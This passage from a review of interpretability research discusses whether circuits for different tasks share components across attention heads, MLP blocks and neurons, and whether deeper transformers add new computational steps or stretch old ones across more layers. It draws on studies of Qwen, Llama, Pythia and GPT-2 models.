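Venkatesh also reports that fact recall in the Qwen2.5 family suddenly collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the paper gives two different numbers for how many ablations it takes to cause 80% damage in the smallest model. The results table lists one, the same as for the larger models, while the text gives eight. Other figures in the paper fit eight better. Ablating every head in layers 0 and 4, which include the most important head, cut the 0.5B model's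 accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%. That is a relative drop of 77%, so one head from those layers probably did not cause 80% damage by itself. If the table is right, the number of ablations does not change with size, and only the location of the bottleneck does.

Even with better ablations, comparing two families could not settle the role of attention design, because the families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Venkatesh also gave them different prompts, with plain sentences to complete for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5, and the shared facts numbered 84 in one family and 230 in the other. Isolating the effect of attention design would require pairs of models that differ in nothing else. The data do show that, within each family, a much larger model was not reliably harder to break.

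### Whether different tasks use the same parts

A circuit can also be clean in that other tasks make little use of it. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring the damage to others, a check missing from the layer-0 result. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

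For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. The researchers then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons, of which these models have 229,376 to 350,208.

Circuits made of heads and blocks overlapped heavily across tasks. Under the main scoring method, circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined parts, compared with about 5% for two randomly chosen tenths of a model. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text on every task.

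Neuron circuits, by contrast, were mostly specific to their tasks. Different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for the two sets of science questions, and ablating a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the important neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

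One reason for the contrast is that each MLP block in these models contains roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons. If addition uses 50 of them and Boolean logic uses a different 50, the two tasks share the block but no neurons. Two tasks that use the same block therefore do not necessarily share a mechanism. The neuron results are not uniformly clear either, because ablating the neuron circuit for the John-and-Mary task left accuracy unchanged. That task depends mainly on attention heads, at least in GPT-2 small, so neurons may be the wrong components to study for it.

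The circuit found for a task also depended on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani repeated everything with a second method, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks, less than the overlap between different tasks under the main method. The basic contrast between blocks and neurons appeared with both methods.

These experiments don't show how overlap changes with model size. Each of the three families appears at only one size, so a difference between a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could come from something other than size. Li and Subramani also fixed the share of parts that could enter each example's circuit at 10%, which is about 23 of the 234 heads and blocks in the smallest graph and about 119 of the 1,188 in the largest. A larger model would therefore get a larger circuit regardless of how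 many parts the task needs.

Block-level overlap between tasks could stay high in much larger models even if the tasks used entirely separate neurons, because a wider block still counts as one part. Neuron-level overlap is already close to zero at 2 to 4 billion parameters, so it has little room to fall. The most informative test would start with smaller models, where crowding should force tasks to share neurons, and measure the overlap as model size increases within a family such as Pythia. It would choose circuits by a faithfulness target rather than a fixed share of the model's parts.

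## Whether added layers bring new steps or spread out the old ones

Counting a circuit's heads and connections does not show how many steps the circuit takes, because ten heads can work side by side in one layer or one after another in ten. Each part of a transformer can read only what earlier parts have written, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. For example, a model that has not memorised the employer of Maria's mother must first look up the mother, then look up her employer in a later layer.

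A deeper model could use its extra layers for steps that don't fit in a shallower model, or it could spread the same steps over more layers. For example, a 12-layer model might detect the repeated name in the John-and-Mary sentence in one layer, while a 48-layer model does it over four layers that each make a quarter of the change. The deeper model's circuit would have more heads, just as larger Pythia models had circuits with more nodes, but its algorithm would be no more complex.

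### What each layer contributes

Most of the evidence comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, usually on ten grade-school maths problems, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama 3.1 models and the Qwen 3 family.

First they measured how much each layer changes the residual stream. If $h_l$ is the stream that enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the layer's attention heads and MLP block add to it, the layer's relative contribution is

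$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

This ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is inevitable because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If 80 layers each added an independent update of length 1, the ratio would be about 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. But that decline is smooth, so it cannot explain the sharp drop near the middle.

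The updates changed direction at the same point. Layers in much of the first half tended to cancel what was already in the residual stream, while those in the second half mostly strengthened it. Csordás and colleagues warn that this measure is hard to interpret because feature directions overlap, and that it can miss a layer that erases one feature while writing another.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the next token, so they seem to adjust the prediction independently of one another. Except for a few at the very top, they had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens.

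The logit lens gave a similar result. This method applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to approach the final one at about the point where the layers' contributions dropped.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers barely used what the layers before them had computed at previous tokens, and it started to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Even within one family, a larger model may distribute its computation across layers differently.

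### Harder problems did not use more layers

If a model solves a problem in stages, later stages should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average, which shows whether later layers still need information from that token. In an arithmetic problem, the model needed every number until about the middle of the network, including those used only in the last operation.

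They also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later computation:

$$d = \sum_l l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The score should rise with difficulty if a model uses later layers for harder problems. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of a set of competition maths problems and across questions that required chaining different numbers of facts (hops). With only 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small shift.

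Training on ordinary text may be part of the reason. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems only slightly changed how it used depth.

Extra layers still seem to help. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 openly available models, deeper ones scored higher on standard tests, even after controlling for width. A deeper model may therefore do the same task better by refining its answer.

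### Matching the layers of two models

The most direct comparison between depths used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the larger model's stream at layer $l$ from the smaller model's stream at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14\mathrm{B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5\mathrm{B}})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14\mathrm{B}}\rVert}$$

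Training on all 28 × 48 = 1,344 layer pairs took 80 GPU-days, which limited the study to this one pair of models. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger. The study concludes that the larger model is probably a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that the 14B model does everything the 1.5B model does and then adds new steps. If it worked that way, its first 28 layers would match the smaller model's layers one to one, and its last 20 would be hard to predict.

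New steps inserted between the old ones would be much harder to detect. Suppose the smaller model carries out steps A, B and C, and the larger one carries out A, a new step, B, another new step and C. Step B is in the middle of both models, so the best matches would still be at the same relative depth.

A new step could also barely change the error. Suppose the map's usual error is 0.40, and the larger model computes something new that makes up 1% of the squared length of its stream. If the map misses it completely, the error rises only to $\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.01}$, or about 0.41. A result that decides the answer to a hard question could easily be that small a part of the stream.

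Layers at similar relative depths also tend to match between models with no special connection. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 web texts and, at every layer, found the ten texts that produced the activity most similar to each text's own. Layers at similar relative depths shared the most neighbours, and this held for every pair of models.

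Every language model starts with its input tokens and ends with a prediction of the next one. If two models both change their residual streams gradually in between, their layers at similar relative depths will tend to match, whether or not one model spreads the other's steps over more layers.

The stretching isn't uniform either. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama 3.1 70B with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to few in the smaller. They suggest that models of any size need about the same early layers to parse their input, and that the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model compresses. The comparison cannot show whether the extra middle layers take smaller steps or do additional work. The pattern also differed for some kinds of text.

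Stretching is easier to establish when researchers know the algorithm. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained transformers on artificial languages whose sentences come from a four-level tree of rules. The best way to predict the next word takes seven steps, three up the tree from the words seen so far and four back down to the next word. Activity in the trained eight-layer networks closely matched the intermediate results of these steps.

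When the team varied the number of layers, the deeper networks showed the same progression stretched over more layers. Networks below a minimum depth would predict less accurately. The stretching is good evidence that transformers spread a known computation over the added layers when there is nothing further to learn, although the team compared the networks by the similarity of their activity and did not trace circuits. Eight-layer networks also moved towards a shortcut that takes five steps instead of seven when the training sentences did not mix the two languages.

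### Effective depth across the Qwen 2.5 family

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from computing an answer to refining it, and estimated it in three ways. The first is where layers start to strengthen the stream instead of cancelling parts of it. The second is where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The third is where the top five tokens of the two predictions begin to overlap by more than 30%. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on grade-school maths, with the share of the network up to and including that layer:

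| Model | Layers | Starts to strengthen | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of the network. The first measure supports this, while the other two drift upwards from the smallest model. The measures also disagree about how much of the network is left for refinement. In the 14B model, refinement takes up the last 15 layers by the first measure, the last six by the second and the last two by the third.

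The measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter variant, the second measure put the transition at layer 20 on a commonsense test, layer 24 on competition maths and layer 1 on grade-school maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability, particularly in the two measures based on the logit lens.

The family includes only three depths, since the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. Effective depth that stays a constant share of the layers would also be compatible with new steps. In a model with twice the layers, effective depth would double whether the model carried out twice as many distinct steps before it began refining or stretched the old steps.

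A similar division of labour also appears outside language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on protein sequences, a subset of layers does most of the useful computation, while the others mainly refine it.

### Evidence that some models use later layers for harder steps

Hu and colleagues also found no increase in effective depth on harder problems, but Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly disagree in a later paper, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. Each answer required combining 2 to 10 relationships and was always a single token, such as "grandson".

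They argue that earlier measures understated the effect by averaging over many tokens. If only one token in a 100-token answer needs a long chain of reasoning, and the model uses ten more layers for it, the average rises by only 0.1 layers.

In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens first gave right answers to easy stories several layers earlier than to hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such gap, but they also did badly on stories of every length, so there is little to compare. Qwen 2.5 7B has no more layers than the 1.5B model, so extra depth cannot explain why it shows this gap.

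Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the model's original activity at one layer and one word, to find where the model holds that information and when it passes it on. In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers, so the models spread the work of combining relationships over more layers. The team calls the evidence from these ordinary models limited. The evidence was much clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they retrained fully on the task, although those models lost their general language ability.

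*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that language models settle easy predictions, such as common function words, in early layers and use later ones to recall facts and reason. This suggests that deeper models don't stretch every computation over their full depth, since easy and hard predictions would then settle at the same point. On a simple task, some added layers may therefore contribute very little, instead of adding new steps or splitting old ones into smaller increments.

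Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, show that layers can also carry out distinct steps. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four hops, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a question that differed in one intermediate person. When the first intermediate person differed, the replacement had the largest effect in the first layer. For the second person the effect was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later ones it was in deeper layers. The models looked up one person after another, as the problem requires.

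This took a lot of training data. With 500 people and 20 relationships, about 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops, but four hops took 2 million. Ordinary text may rarely contain so many examples of one kind of chain, which could explain why Csordás and colleagues found no such sequence.

Yao and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that answers $k$-hop questions needs at least

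$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads per layer. For 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the bound does not rise above one layer until $k$ exceeds about 1.2 million. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the proof that real models need more layers for more hops.

### From whole layers to one task's circuit

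A deeper model does not necessarily need more steps for the same task. For example, a two-hop question still has two hops. A deeper model would add steps mainly if the shallower one had relied on a shortcut, such as a memorised answer, and the deeper one worked the answer out.

Measurements of whole layers cannot settle this for one task. A layer's contribution combines the work of all its heads and thousands of neurons, and a circuit may use only a few of them. A layer that mostly refines predictions could still contain the head that copies "Mary" to the output. The linear maps have the same limitation, because they are fitted to predict the whole stream and do not show whether they preserve the signal a particular task uses.

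Evidence about particular tasks is scarcer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) cites work by Biran and colleagues, who found that language models resolve the two hops of a question at different layers and token positions. The best evidence that a model can have more layers without more steps in its circuit comes from Tigges and colleagues, who found that Pythia models with 12 and 32 layers used the same three main steps on the John-and-Mary task. However, the 32-layer model was also wider, and the known steps left part of the effect unexplained.

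Even if a larger model uses the same steps, its extra heads can work in parallel or in a chain. Suppose four heads in successive layers raise the score of "Mary". They could fit into a single layer of a shallower model if they all read the same earlier signal, but they need all four layers if each one amplifies what the previous head wrote. The skipping experiments suggest that late layers mostly work in parallel. If so, their redundancy is more like averaging over copies than like a longer computation.

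Researchers could test whether added layers bring new steps or spread out the old ones by running the same task on models of different depths and tracing the longest chain of attention heads in which each head depends on the one before. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are a reasonable starting point because they have the same width, but they also differ in heads per layer, so a controlled test would need models trained to differ only in depth.
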